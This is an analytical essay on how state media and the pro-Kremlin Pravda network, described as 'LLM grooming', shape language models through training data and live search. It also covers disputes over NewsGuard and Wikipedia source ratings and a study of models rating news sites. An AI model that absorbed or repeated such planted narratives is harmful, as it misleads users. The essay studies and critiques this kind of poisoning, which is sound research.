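In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched for state media pages in FineWeb, the crawl that FineWeb-Edu comes from, and in FineWeb's multilingual counterpart. They use "state media" for any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. They took their list of outlets from the State Media Monitor database, which also rates how much editorial control each government has.

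State media supplied only 0.2% to 0.6% of English pages. The proportion of those pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The increase from about 60% in mid-2024 happened mainly because independent outlets blocked web crawlers and controlled outlets did not. The controlled outlets did not publish much more during that time.

The 93% figure is easy to misread because it partly reflects a change in labels. Li and colleagues applied the database's 2025 labels to every year, and in 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from the independent group to the controlled one. As a result, more "controlled" English pages come from the United States than from Russia. With the 2022 labels, the proportion still rises from 33% to 82%.

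State media make up much more of the available text in some smaller languages.

| Language | Share of all pages from state media (%) | Share of those from controlled outlets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| Hausa | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| Khmer | 6.8 | 85.1 |
| Māori | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 |

In Norwegian Nynorsk and Māori, the high share comes entirely from independent broadcasters, so a high share is not necessarily a sign of propaganda. But when a few outlets write so much of the text, a model that learns about sources from agreement between documents has less text from other outlets to compare theirs with.

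*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that such text affects models' answers. It reports six linked studies, five of them on China, where the researchers could identify particular articles that the state had written or selected. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content.

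They compared these articles with almost 190 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, and counted a match when two documents shared many runs of five words. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. The matches outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1, but that ratio includes copies of state articles on any site and only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers looked for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

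Only 12% of the documents that repeated the state's wording came from a known government or news site. A model that had correctly learned how much to trust Xinhua, China's state news agency, could not use that knowledge to discount a forum post that repeats official phrases without naming Xinhua. A developer who blocked a list of state outlets would also miss most of these documents.

The researchers tested whether commercial models had trained on such text by giving them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This is good evidence that the wording was in their training data, though it doesn't show which sources the wording came from or whether it affected the opinions the models express.

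To test the effect on answers, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, a model with 13 billion weights trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The sets were scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on similar topics and from similar dates, and a sample of other web text. They then gave every version the same post-training in English and asked it questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged which answers were more favourable to the Chinese government.

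After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country.

Because the researchers controlled the training text, the experiment shows that training on scripted news can make a model's answers more favourable. The comparison with unscripted news also shows that not just any Chinese coverage of the same events would have had this effect. The experiment can't show how much of the slant in a commercial model comes from state media. Llama 2 had been trained on so little Chinese that the new articles made up a large part of its Chinese training text. They also came near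 the end of training, when new text tends to have more influence. A commercial model is trained on such articles among trillions of other tokens and then goes through much more post-training.

The researchers therefore tested commercial models for the same pattern by asking questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. With GPT-3.5, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, compared with 52.8% for other subjects, which is about what guessing would produce. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figures for the larger GPT-4o and Claude Opus were 84.0% and 88.2%. The pattern also appeared with questions from real users.

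Factors other than state media could also explain this pattern. Censorship removes critical text from the Chinese web, and people who write in Chinese may view China more favourably for other reasons. A comparison of 37 countries, each with a language largely confined to it, helps a little. Where the press was less free, models gave more favourable answers about the government in the local language than in English. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the balance of answers about the war in Ukraine also changes with the language of the question, but it does not trace any narrative through training data. Both findings are correlations, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways.

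These studies measured how favourable the answers were and did not test the model's trust in a named source. The added training may have taught the model claims and phrases without teaching it anything about who published them.

State media can also affect a model's answers through retrieval, with no change to the model. Li and colleagues added state media articles to prompts asking four models which country a disputed territory belongs to. With these articles, the models' English answers agreed with Wikipedia less often in 8 of 16 tests and more often in 2. Wikipedia articles increased agreement in 7 of 8 tests, but partly because Wikipedia also supplied the answers counted as correct.

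When the researchers questioned the models in each country's language and gave them only that country's state media articles, answers differed more between languages, especially if the articles were in English. Giving the models articles from all the countries that claimed a territory made the answers more consistent, but also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may handle such articles differently.

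### Stories planted for machines to find

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin stories in dozens of languages, has almost no human readers. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, while the network published an estimated 3.6 million articles a year. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested that the network's purpose was to influence AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

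NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Its analysts asked about each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a question written as if by a user trying to produce misinformation. NewsGuard's report *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of 450 responses, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no clear answer in the rest.

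The well-known 33% figure doesn't measure the network's influence. A third of the questions came from the malicious user, and NewsGuard did not publish separate results for them. NewsGuard also counted a response as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a note of caution. The network copies its stories from Russian state media and other sites, so a chatbot could have found the same claim elsewhere. Of the roughly 150 responses that repeated a claim, at least 95 did not link to the network, although two of the chatbots never cite sources.

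The clearest evidence concerns live search. Chatbots linked directly to false stories on Pravda sites in 56 responses, some of which debunked the story they linked to. One of the claims, that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump, appeared in February 2025, weeks before NewsGuard published its results in March, so developers are very unlikely to have trained the chatbots on it by then. NewsGuard also warns that the network could saturate training data, which is plausible, but NewsGuard did not test it.

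Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argue that the chatbots' mistakes come from data voids, which are topics that reputable sources cover so little that a search returns whatever else exists. In April 2025 they used accounts in Manchester and Bern to ask four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each one to allow for random variation. Of the 416 responses, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four responses, about 1%, used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

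How often the chatbots cited Pravda depended heavily on the type of question. Three questions were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of their 96 responses cited Pravda. Five came from NewsGuard's test and produced 14 citations in 160 responses. The other five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, and produced 20 citations in 160 responses. Almost all the citations came from Microsoft's Copilot.

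The difference between 33% and 5% is smaller than it seems, because Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions. Their results show that an ordinary user asking about a prominent claim was unlikely to see a Pravda link. They are weaker evidence against deliberate planting, because a planted story is most likely to succeed where nobody else has written about the subject. Both explanations therefore predict more citations for obscure questions. The researchers argue that a campaign to exploit gaps would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes stories on popular and obscure topics alike. But republishing that broadly will fill some gaps even if nobody planned it.

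The study also cannot separate the effects of training from those of search. Its *Additional methodological details appendix* (2025) states that all four chatbots could search the web and decided when to do so. A citation suggests that an answer came from search, but an uncited false answer could have come from either search or training.

Planted stories might enter training text through Wikipedia. DFRLab, a research group that investigates disinformation, found in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources. Developers use Wikipedia both as training text and as an example of good writing for their filters, so a false claim in a Wikipedia article would probably survive filtering. DFRLab raises this as a concern but does not trace any claim from Wikipedia into a model.

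Chatbots did better in a test that NPR, the American public radio network, published with NewsGuard in August 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes 30 questions based on 15 false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The testers asked about each narrative twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six chatbots rejected the premise.

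The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time on average. To count as a debunking, a response had to correct the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. NPR also compared how often chatbots and ordinary search engines failed to challenge a narrative at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

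This does not directly measure progress since 2025, because the narratives were different and there were no malicious prompts. NewsGuard had also fact-checked every narrative, so these stories may have been easier to debunk than uninvestigated ones. Google objected that the questions were rare and that some of its supposed failures gave users useful context.

The NPR test mostly measures what chatbots do with live search. All six had web access, and their training can have covered few of the narratives, which first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, the month of the test. Training could still have taught the chatbots which sources to doubt. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. It may have learned to be wary of those sources in pretraining or post-training,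 or it may have repeated a warning from a page it had just found.

Claude's unsuccessful responses cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. The sites may have misled it, or they may have been most of what a search could find on the harder questions. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that his own work supports the idea that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers have also found that having fact-checks in the training data can greatly improve models' answers, so a published correction may help even when a chatbot doesn't search.

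## NewsGuard and Wikipedia's source list: how sources are rated and why the ratings are disputed

Researchers often compare a language model's judgements of news outlets with expert ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check or NewsGuard, the company that tested chatbots on the Pravda network's false claims. If those ratings have a political slant, a model that agrees with them has the same slant. Some American conservatives say the ratings are slanted and make a similar complaint about the list of sources that Wikipedia's editors keep.

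### How NewsGuard scores a site

Steven Brill, who started Court TV, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of the Wall Street Journal, founded NewsGuard in 2018. Its staff have rated 38,742 news sources, including 12,765 websites, according to the complaint that opened NewsGuard's lawsuit against the US government (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). The staff judge each website on nine criteria, and NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists how many points each is worth.

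| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
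| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names the people who produce the content | 5 |

A site gets either all the points for a criterion or none, and it gets all of them if the criterion doesn't apply, for example because the site carries no advertising. NewsGuard calls a site with 75 to 99 points "generally credible", tells readers to "proceed with caution" at 40 to 59, and advises "maximum caution" below 40. It used to show a green mark for scores of 60 and above and a red one for lower scores, but readers now see the number instead, according to NewsGuard's *Note to Users*.

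An analyst trained as a journalist drafts the assessment and contacts the site for comment if it seems likely to fail any criterion. At least one senior editor and both chief executives then review the draft. NewsGuard publishes the result as a "Nutrition Label", with its reasons and any reply from the site.

NewsGuard's score does not measure how often an outlet is right. The criteria on false content, responsible reporting, corrections and headlines bear directly on accuracy and are together worth 62.5 points, but none of them is an error rate. Analysts judge whether a site publishes enough falsehood to risk seriously misleading a visitor, and NewsGuard does not specify how many false claims would make a site fail. The other 37.5 points are for openness and for separating opinion from news. A site that hid its owners, editors and writers, and the role of its advertisers, but met every other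 criterion would score 75. NewsGuard acknowledges a weakness in this approach, that excellent news sites in dangerous countries lose 5 points for withholding their writers' names to protect them.

NewsGuard gives the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American news site, a score of 80 out of 100. The site's own article, *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*, explains the two deductions, neither of which was for getting a story wrong. NewsGuard deducted 7.5 points because the site discloses its owner only on its terms of service page, where an ordinary reader is unlikely to look. It deducted the other 12.5 under the criterion on news and opinion, because the site advances a conservative point of view through its choice of stories without disclosing that view to readers.

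NewsGuard once said in its label for the Free Beacon that the site occasionally published false information. The only example it gave was a story about a voter registration group's partnership with a medical software company. When the Free Beacon produced some of the group's web pages, which supported the story, NewsGuard removed the example but did not accept that the story was right. The score stayed the same. Under a pass-or-fail rule, one disputed story changes the score only if it takes a site over the threshold.

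Media Bias/Fact Check, which Dave Van Zandt started in 2015, is a much smaller operation that gives each outlet two separate ratings. One places the outlet on a left–right scale, which NewsGuard doesn't have. The other grades its factual reporting from very low to very high, based largely on failed fact checks, sourcing and transparency. Separate ratings let researchers check whether outlets on one side get worse grades for accuracy. But the grades may still be unfair, because fact-checkers choose which claims to examine, and an outlet they examine more often has more chances to fail.

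### What agreement between raters can show

In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of ratings from fact-checkers and researchers. The sets generally correlated highly with each other, and the researchers concluded that experts broadly agree on the relative quality of news sites. Such agreement would be less likely if the ratings were mostly personal opinion.

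They then combined the ratings into a single score for each of 11,520 sites, more than any earlier set covered. Because the sets cover different sites, the first of two steps was imputation, which estimates each missing rating from the existing ones. For example, if sites that get 90 from one rater usually get about 85 from another, 85 is a sensible estimate when the second rating is missing. The combined score for a site that only one rater has assessed therefore mostly reflects that rater's opinion.

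The second step was principal component analysis. In its usual form, this puts every rater's scores on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then takes a weighted sum:

combined score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₆z₆

Here z₁ is the site's score from the first rater and w₁ is the weight for that rater. The method picks the weights that make the combined score vary as much as possible from site to site, subject to the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Raters who tend to agree with the others get more weight. If every pair of raters had a correlation of 0.8, all six weights would be equal, and the combined score would account for (1 + 5 × 0.8) ÷ 6, or 83%, of the variation in the ratings.

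Averaging like this removes the mistakes of individual raters. It can't remove a slant that they share. Suppose that each rater's score for a site is the sum of three independent parts:

score = quality + shared slant + the rater's own error

The correlation between two raters is then

r = [Var(quality) + Var(slant)] ÷ [Var(quality) + Var(slant) + Var(error)]

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much each part differs between sites. If quality has a variance of 0.8, slant 0 and error 0.2, the correlation is 0.8. If quality has a variance of 0.5, slant 0.3 and error 0.2, the correlation is also 0.8. Someone who saw only the ratings could not tell these cases apart, and in the second case the combined score would carry the slant along with the quality. A single rater who had no slant would look like an outlier, and the method would give that rater less weight.

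Raters could share a slant because they have similar training, read the same fact checks, and start from similar ideas about good journalism. *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (2022), which compares the procedures of two rating organisations, notes that both took their criteria from principles of good journalism and that the two sets of criteria are similar but not identical. Some of the agreement between raters is therefore about what to measure.

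Combined scores can also feed into each other. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, has built its own consensus score from several lists. Its *Consensus Credibility Scores* requires that a rater's ratings appear in other reputable sources, such as peer-reviewed research or newspapers of record, and that the rater have an explicit commitment to non-partisanship that no available evidence contradicts. The first rule favours raters that established institutions already trust, including newspapers that the raters themselves rate. The largest list that Science Feedback admits has 11,519 sites, one fewer than Lin and colleagues' set, and is probably the same list. If so, Science Feedback is counting a consensus of six raters as a single rater, and any of the six that it also admits directly would count twice.

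Goldman's argument about followers implies that six raters who draw on the same fact checks provide less evidence than six who work independently. The raters' agreement still makes it unlikely that NewsGuard's scores just reflect its analysts' whims, so a critic who thinks the scores are slanted has to explain why other raters have a similar slant. Language models' ratings also tend to agree with those of these experts, but they are even less independent because the models may have been trained on the experts' verdicts.

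### Newsmax and China Daily

The Free Beacon's main example against NewsGuard compares Newsmax, a conservative American channel and website, with China Daily, an English-language newspaper owned by the Chinese state. Newsmax scores 20 and China Daily 44.5. China Global Television Network, which NewsGuard calls a mouthpiece of the Chinese Communist Party, also scores 44.5. The Federalist and One America News, which are also conservative American outlets, score 17.5 and 22.5. The Free Beacon argues that a model trained on these scores would treat many American sources as less reliable than Chinese propaganda.

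Of the 24.5 points between China Daily (44.5) and Newsmax (20), 22 come from a single pass-or-fail decision on false content. Every criterion except the two largest, false content (22 points) and responsible reporting (18 points), is worth a multiple of 2.5 points. China Daily can therefore have scored 44.5 only by passing the false-content criterion and failing the one on responsible reporting, and Newsmax can have scored 20 only by failing both. On the other seven criteria, China Daily earned 22.5 points and Newsmax 20. Had NewsGuard failed China Daily on false content too, the scores would have been close, and the comparison would probably have attracted little attention.

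Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, defended the decision to the Free Beacon. He said that Newsmax published false or egregiously misleading claims often enough to fail and that China Daily did not, although China Daily denies considerable evidence of abuses against the Uyghurs. One of Newsmax's alleged inaccuracies came in an interview about a woman shot dead by an immigration agent in Minneapolis. The guest concluded from video that she had been accelerating directly toward the agent, but analyses by the Washington Post and the New York Times contradicted him. NewsGuard treats such analyses as evidence against a claim, while a reader who distrusts those newspapers could see this as one part of the press judging another.

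Skibinski also conceded that some of China Daily's claims may be false without anyone being able to prove it, because the Chinese government controls so much information. NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it, which he thinks is better than guessing. Gene Hamilton, president of the conservative group America First Legal, told the Free Beacon that NewsGuard would do better not to rate Chinese outlets at all.

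The concession explains how China Daily could outscore Newsmax without any hostility to conservatives. It also means the two scores aren't comparable. Finding few provable falsehoods is good evidence of accuracy in a country where rival reporters, courts and researchers can check what an outlet publishes, but weak evidence where they can't. A developer who put both scores in one training set would lose that distinction.

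NewsGuard answers the broader charge of bias by pointing to conservative outlets that score higher than liberal ones. Fox News scores 20 points higher than MSNBC, the Washington Examiner scores higher than the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller scores higher than the Daily Kos. It also says that left-wing outlets complain too, and that a court dismissed a defamation suit from one of them, Consortium News. Skibinski accused the Free Beacon of "cherry-picking" its examples, but NewsGuard also chose its own pairs, and a rater with a moderate slant would still give some outlets it disfavored higher scores than some it favored. The Free Beacon acknowledges these exceptions but cites several studies in which left-leaning outlets score higher on average. It also counted political donations by NewsGuard's executives and advisers between 2015 and 2022, and found that 20 had given to Democrats and 6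 to Republicans. The donations are a reason to check for slant, but they don't show that any score is wrong.

Critics such as Mike Benz, a former State Department official, fear that NewsGuard could come to control which sources AI models draw on. NewsGuard has marketed its data to AI companies since 2023, but Skibinski said that none of them license its ratings of American news sites, only a smaller product about Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. Anthropic and Microsoft told the Free Beacon that they do not train models on NewsGuard's data, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not respond. So when a model's ratings resemble NewsGuard's, a licensing deal is probably not the reason.

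### The Federal Trade Commission's case

The US government became involved in the dispute because of advertising. Companies use automated systems to buy advertising space on tens of thousands of websites at once, and some pay NewsGuard to help keep their adverts off sites that might embarrass them. A low score can therefore reduce a site's advertising revenue.

In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, wrote that NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. President Trump made him chairman in January 2025. In May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. The demand had 31 parts and covered the company's ratings, methods, customers and correspondence since its founding.

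The FTC alleges that the biggest advertising agencies colluded through their trade associations, agreeing on a common minimum standard of "brand safety" when they should have been competing to offer clients different ones. Sites that fell below the standard because of "misinformation" risked losing all advertising. According to the FTC, NewsGuard and a similar organisation, the Global Disinformation Index, used the misinformation label to cut off money from political views they disliked. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson rejects the idea that the FTC was singling NewsGuard out, since it had also sent demands to advertising agencies, trade associations and other raters, and 17 demands were still outstanding.

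NewsGuard calls the investigation retaliation for its journalism. It says it has less than 0.1% of the market for brand-safety tools, which it considers too little to make it a plausible target in a competition case. It also says it handed over more than 40,000 pages before concluding that cooperation was futile. Its legal costs approached 30% of what it earned from brand-safety services. NewsGuard also quotes an interview in which Ferguson said that regulators "can cost you a lot of money" and that the easiest thing for a company to do is comply.

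The more lasting measure was a condition the FTC set in September 2025, when it gave final approval for the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic. The merged company may not steer clients' advertising on the basis of, among other things, "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or adherence to journalistic standards set by a third party. The June draft had referred only to political or ideological viewpoints, but the FTC revised it after comments from Newsmax, the British channel GB News and the conservative organisation CPAC. NewsGuard sees this as the FTC blacklisting it at the urging of Newsmax, which it says resented its own low rating. Ferguson replies that the order does not mention NewsGuard, that it covers every service of this kind, and that the commenters had pointed out a real gap. MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological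 Restrictions* notes that Omnicom can still consider such factors if a client tells it to.

The order's wording goes further than the Free Beacon's complaint, which is that NewsGuard applies its criteria unevenly. A fairer rater could correct that. The order treats a judgement that a report is false as a kind of political viewpoint, and by that definition no accuracy rating could be neutral.

NewsGuard sued the FTC on February 6, 2026. In April, three more advertising groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, accepted similar orders without admitting wrongdoing, UPI reported. The next day the FTC dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records and told the court that it no longer needed them because of the settlement. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made matters worse, because more agencies now had to avoid its ratings. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media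 ratings* reports that the judge, Dabney Friedrich, then denied a preliminary injunction. According to NewsGuard's lawyer, she found that the company had not shown irreparable harm, which leaves open whether the FTC broke the law.

The FTC has since reached a similar settlement with Havas, so the six largest agencies are now all under such orders. NewsGuard appealed Friedrich's decision, and its lawyer argued before a federal appeals court on October 6, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). The judges asked what kind of harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

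Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, received a similar demand on the same day as NewsGuard and has had more success opposing it. A judge blocked the demand in August 2025 and called the case a straightforward violation of the First Amendment. Media Matters (2026) says the FTC settled the following May, withdrew the demand and promised not to issue a similar one.

These cases are unlikely to establish whether NewsGuard's ratings are fair. NewsGuard argues that the government may not punish its opinions even if they are biased. The FTC's collusion claim is about an agreement between advertising agencies, and the agencies settled before a court could test the evidence.

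### How Wikipedia's editors judge a source

Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a public list of "perennial sources", meaning sources whose reliability they have repeatedly discussed. They do not give the sources scores. A source normally joins the list after two substantial discussions, or after one formal request for comment on the noticeboard where editors debate sources. The list covers only sources that editors have debated, so many excellent specialist publications are missing.

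Any editor can take part in a request for comment. Participants usually choose between four verdicts and give reasons, often with examples of errors or corrections. After about a month, an editor who stayed out of the discussion sums up the outcome, and is supposed to weigh the arguments against Wikipedia's policies, not just count votes. Under those policies, a source's reliability depends on whether it has a reputation for checking facts, its own editors oversee its work, and it corrects mistakes. Use by other reliable sources also counts in its favour, so its standing depends partly on publications that Wikipedia editors already trust.

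| Category | What it means for editors |
|---|---|
| Generally reliable | They can normally cite the source within its area of expertise |
| No consensus | It depends on the claim and the context |
| Generally unreliable | They should normally find a better source |
| Deprecated | They should cite it only in rare cases, such as for what it says about itself, and software warns anyone who tries to add it |
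| Blacklisted | Software blocks links to it, usually because of spam or abuse |

A source's rating can change, as Fox News's did. In 2020, after a discussion with well over a hundred participants, Wikipedia editors agreed that Fox was generally reliable on subjects other than politics and science, but reached no consensus on those two. In 2022 they again reached no consensus, though the summary of the discussion advised against using Fox's political and scientific coverage to support exceptional claims. After further debate, editors lowered the rating of that coverage to generally unreliable, but still rated Fox's other news reporting generally reliable.

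Wikipedia's editors rate MSNBC as generally reliable and Fox News as less so, while NewsGuard scores Fox News 20 points above MSNBC, though both systems claim to judge reliability. Part of the explanation may be that NewsGuard gives one score to a whole site and awards points for disclosure as well as accuracy, whereas Wikipedia's editors treat political coverage separately. Two systems' ratings can correlate highly across thousands of sites and still rank the few that people argue about most in opposite orders.

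Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, complained about the contrast between Fox News and MSNBC in an October 2025 letter to the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. He also objected that editors gave a high rating to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a left-leaning civil rights group, and had blacklisted the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Editors blacklisted Heritage's site after reports that Heritage planned to uncover the identities of anonymous Wikipedia editors, and some feared that links to the site could help it do so, so the case is a poor example of a judgement about accuracy. Two Republicans in the House of Representatives, James Comer and Nancy Mace, had written to the Foundation in August 2025, mainly to ask about organised attempts to manipulate articles.

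Larry Sanger founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales in 2001 and left the following year. In his "Nine Theses" of 2025, he called on Wikipedia to abolish what he calls source blacklists. He believes they shut out most conservative media and so determine which side of a controversy an article can present, even if every editor follows the neutrality rules. Wikipedia had banned Sanger by July 2026, according to the headline of an article linked in Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026).

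The Wikimedia Foundation says that volunteers write Wikipedia's policies and judge its sources, in discussions that anyone can read and join, and that it does not control the results. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that a company is imposing its politics, but not to Sanger, who objects to the volunteers' decisions. An open discussion can still produce a slanted result if most participants lean the same way. But because the discussion is open, critics can read the reasons for a verdict and check the examples that editors relied on.

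The list affects language models even if nobody trains them on it, because they learn from Wikipedia articles, which rarely cite sources that editors have deprecated. Wikipedia repeats many claims from the BBC and few from the Daily Mail, which editors deprecated in 2017, and a model that learns from agreement between documents will pick up that difference.

### Would a fair rater give both sides the same average?

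The charge that unites these disputes is that left-leaning outlets get better ratings than right-leaning ones. Some critics treat the difference as proof of bias, but it has two possible components:

difference in average rating = difference in average accuracy + difference in how leniently the rater treats each side

The left-hand side of this equation alone doesn't show how much of it comes from leniency. A fair rater would give equal averages only if the two groups of outlets were equally accurate, and there is no reason to assume that they are. News organisations on the left and right have different histories, owners and audiences, and their relative accuracy could differ between countries or change over time. Equal averages would not show that a rater was fair either, because the rater might have been more lenient with the less accurate side.

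The average also depends on which outlets it includes. Suppose each side has four large outlets that score 80, and one side also has four tiny sites that score 20. The averages are 80 and 50, even though the rater applied the same standards to every outlet. If the tiny sites have only 2% of their side's readers, weighting by readership raises the 50 to 78.8. One side can therefore average 30 points lower even when the outlets most of its readers use score as high as the other side's.

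NewsGuard's defence that its criteria are apolitical doesn't settle the question either. NewsGuard is right that there is no liberal or conservative way to post corrections. But analysts also have to decide whether a claim is egregiously misleading or a headline misrepresents a story, and their political sympathies could affect those decisions without their noticing. A neutral rule can also have a slanted effect if analysts enforce it selectively.

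Some of this can be tested. NewsGuard took 12.5 points from the Free Beacon for advancing a point of view without disclosing it. A researcher could collect left-leaning and right-leaning sites that don't disclose their politics and count how many on each side NewsGuard penalized for it. If NewsGuard penalized most of the conservative sites and few of the liberal ones, that would show slant, regardless of each side's average score.

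Measuring accuracy needs a different method, because raters and fact-checkers tend to examine claims that have already attracted attention. A better test would draw a random sample of factual claims from each outlet, remove the outlet's name, and give the claims to pairs of checkers with opposing politics. If conservative outlets still had more errors, that would explain at least part of the gap in ratings. If the error rates were the same, the critics would be right that something other than accuracy was lowering the scores. Researchers could also rewrite articles so that the same mistake favoured the other party, and see whether raters judged it as harshly. But removing an outlet's name doesn't hide its politics when they are obvious from the text, and some claims are too contested for opposing checkers to agree on.

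The closest existing evidence comes from a study that changed who rated the sources. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 US election. Users who had shared pro-Trump hashtags posted links to low-quality news sites much more often than users who had shared pro-Biden hashtags. The difference remained when the researchers replaced the experts' ratings with ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and even when they used only Republicans' ratings, so a liberal slant among professional raters can't easily explain it.

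The study measured which links people shared, so popular sites counted for more than obscure ones. Ordinary people may also mark down a site just because they haven't heard of it. The study supports a real difference in quality between the sites the two groups of users shared, but it can't show whether Newsmax deserves a 20, or whether NewsGuard or Wikipedia's editors put Fox News and MSNBC in the right order.

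## Asking models to rate thousands of news sites

Critics dispute the expert ratings, but researchers still use them as the standard for testing how language models judge news outlets. Yang and Menczer, whose audit found that GPT-4o gave Reuters a perfect score, compared nine models with Lin and colleagues' combined expert scores. All nine date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced them.

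### 7,523 web addresses

Four of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and o1-mini), two from Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro) and three from Meta (Llama 3.1 in three sizes). Some of the sites on Lin and colleagues' list no longer exist, so Yang and Menczer kept the 7,523 that also appeared in a 2022 ranking of the world's most popular websites. They gave each model one address at a time and asked for a rating from 0 (very low credibility) to 1 (very high), with a short explanation. A model was supposed to return −1 if it had no information about a site.

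All the models declined to rate sites more often when the sites were obscure, and larger models declined more often than smaller ones from the same company. Only 3,077 sites, or 40.9% of the list, got a rating from all nine models. The Llama models rated more sites than the others, but some of those ratings had no basis. Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 sites by hand and counted clear errors, in which a model confused a site with another organisation or rated a site it had failed to identify. Smaller models made more of these errors than larger ones from the same company, and o1-mini made the most of all.

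Aldf.com belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation. Five models mistook it for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose address is aldf.org, and rated it between 0.8 and 1. A sixth, o1-mini, attributed it to an "American Lebanese Democratic Federation" and gave it 0.7. The other three declined. Someone who saw only the ratings would know that five models closely agreed, but not that all five had the wrong organization in mind.

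### Agreement among models and with experts

The average Spearman correlation between two models' ratings was 0.79, even though the models came from three companies. The average correlation between a model and the experts was 0.50, and it varied little from model to model. These figures cover only the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, so they don't reflect whether a model declined to rate a site when it should have. The results were similar when each pair was compared on every site both had rated.

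Human raters agree with each other more than the models agreed with them. Lin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, according to *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* This is a Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, so it is only roughly comparable to the models' 0.50.

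Larger models did not consistently agree more closely with the experts than smaller ones, and the older GPT-3.5 also reached 0.50. Models were more likely to rate famous outlets, but among the outlets they rated, they ranked the famous ones about as accurately as the obscure ones.

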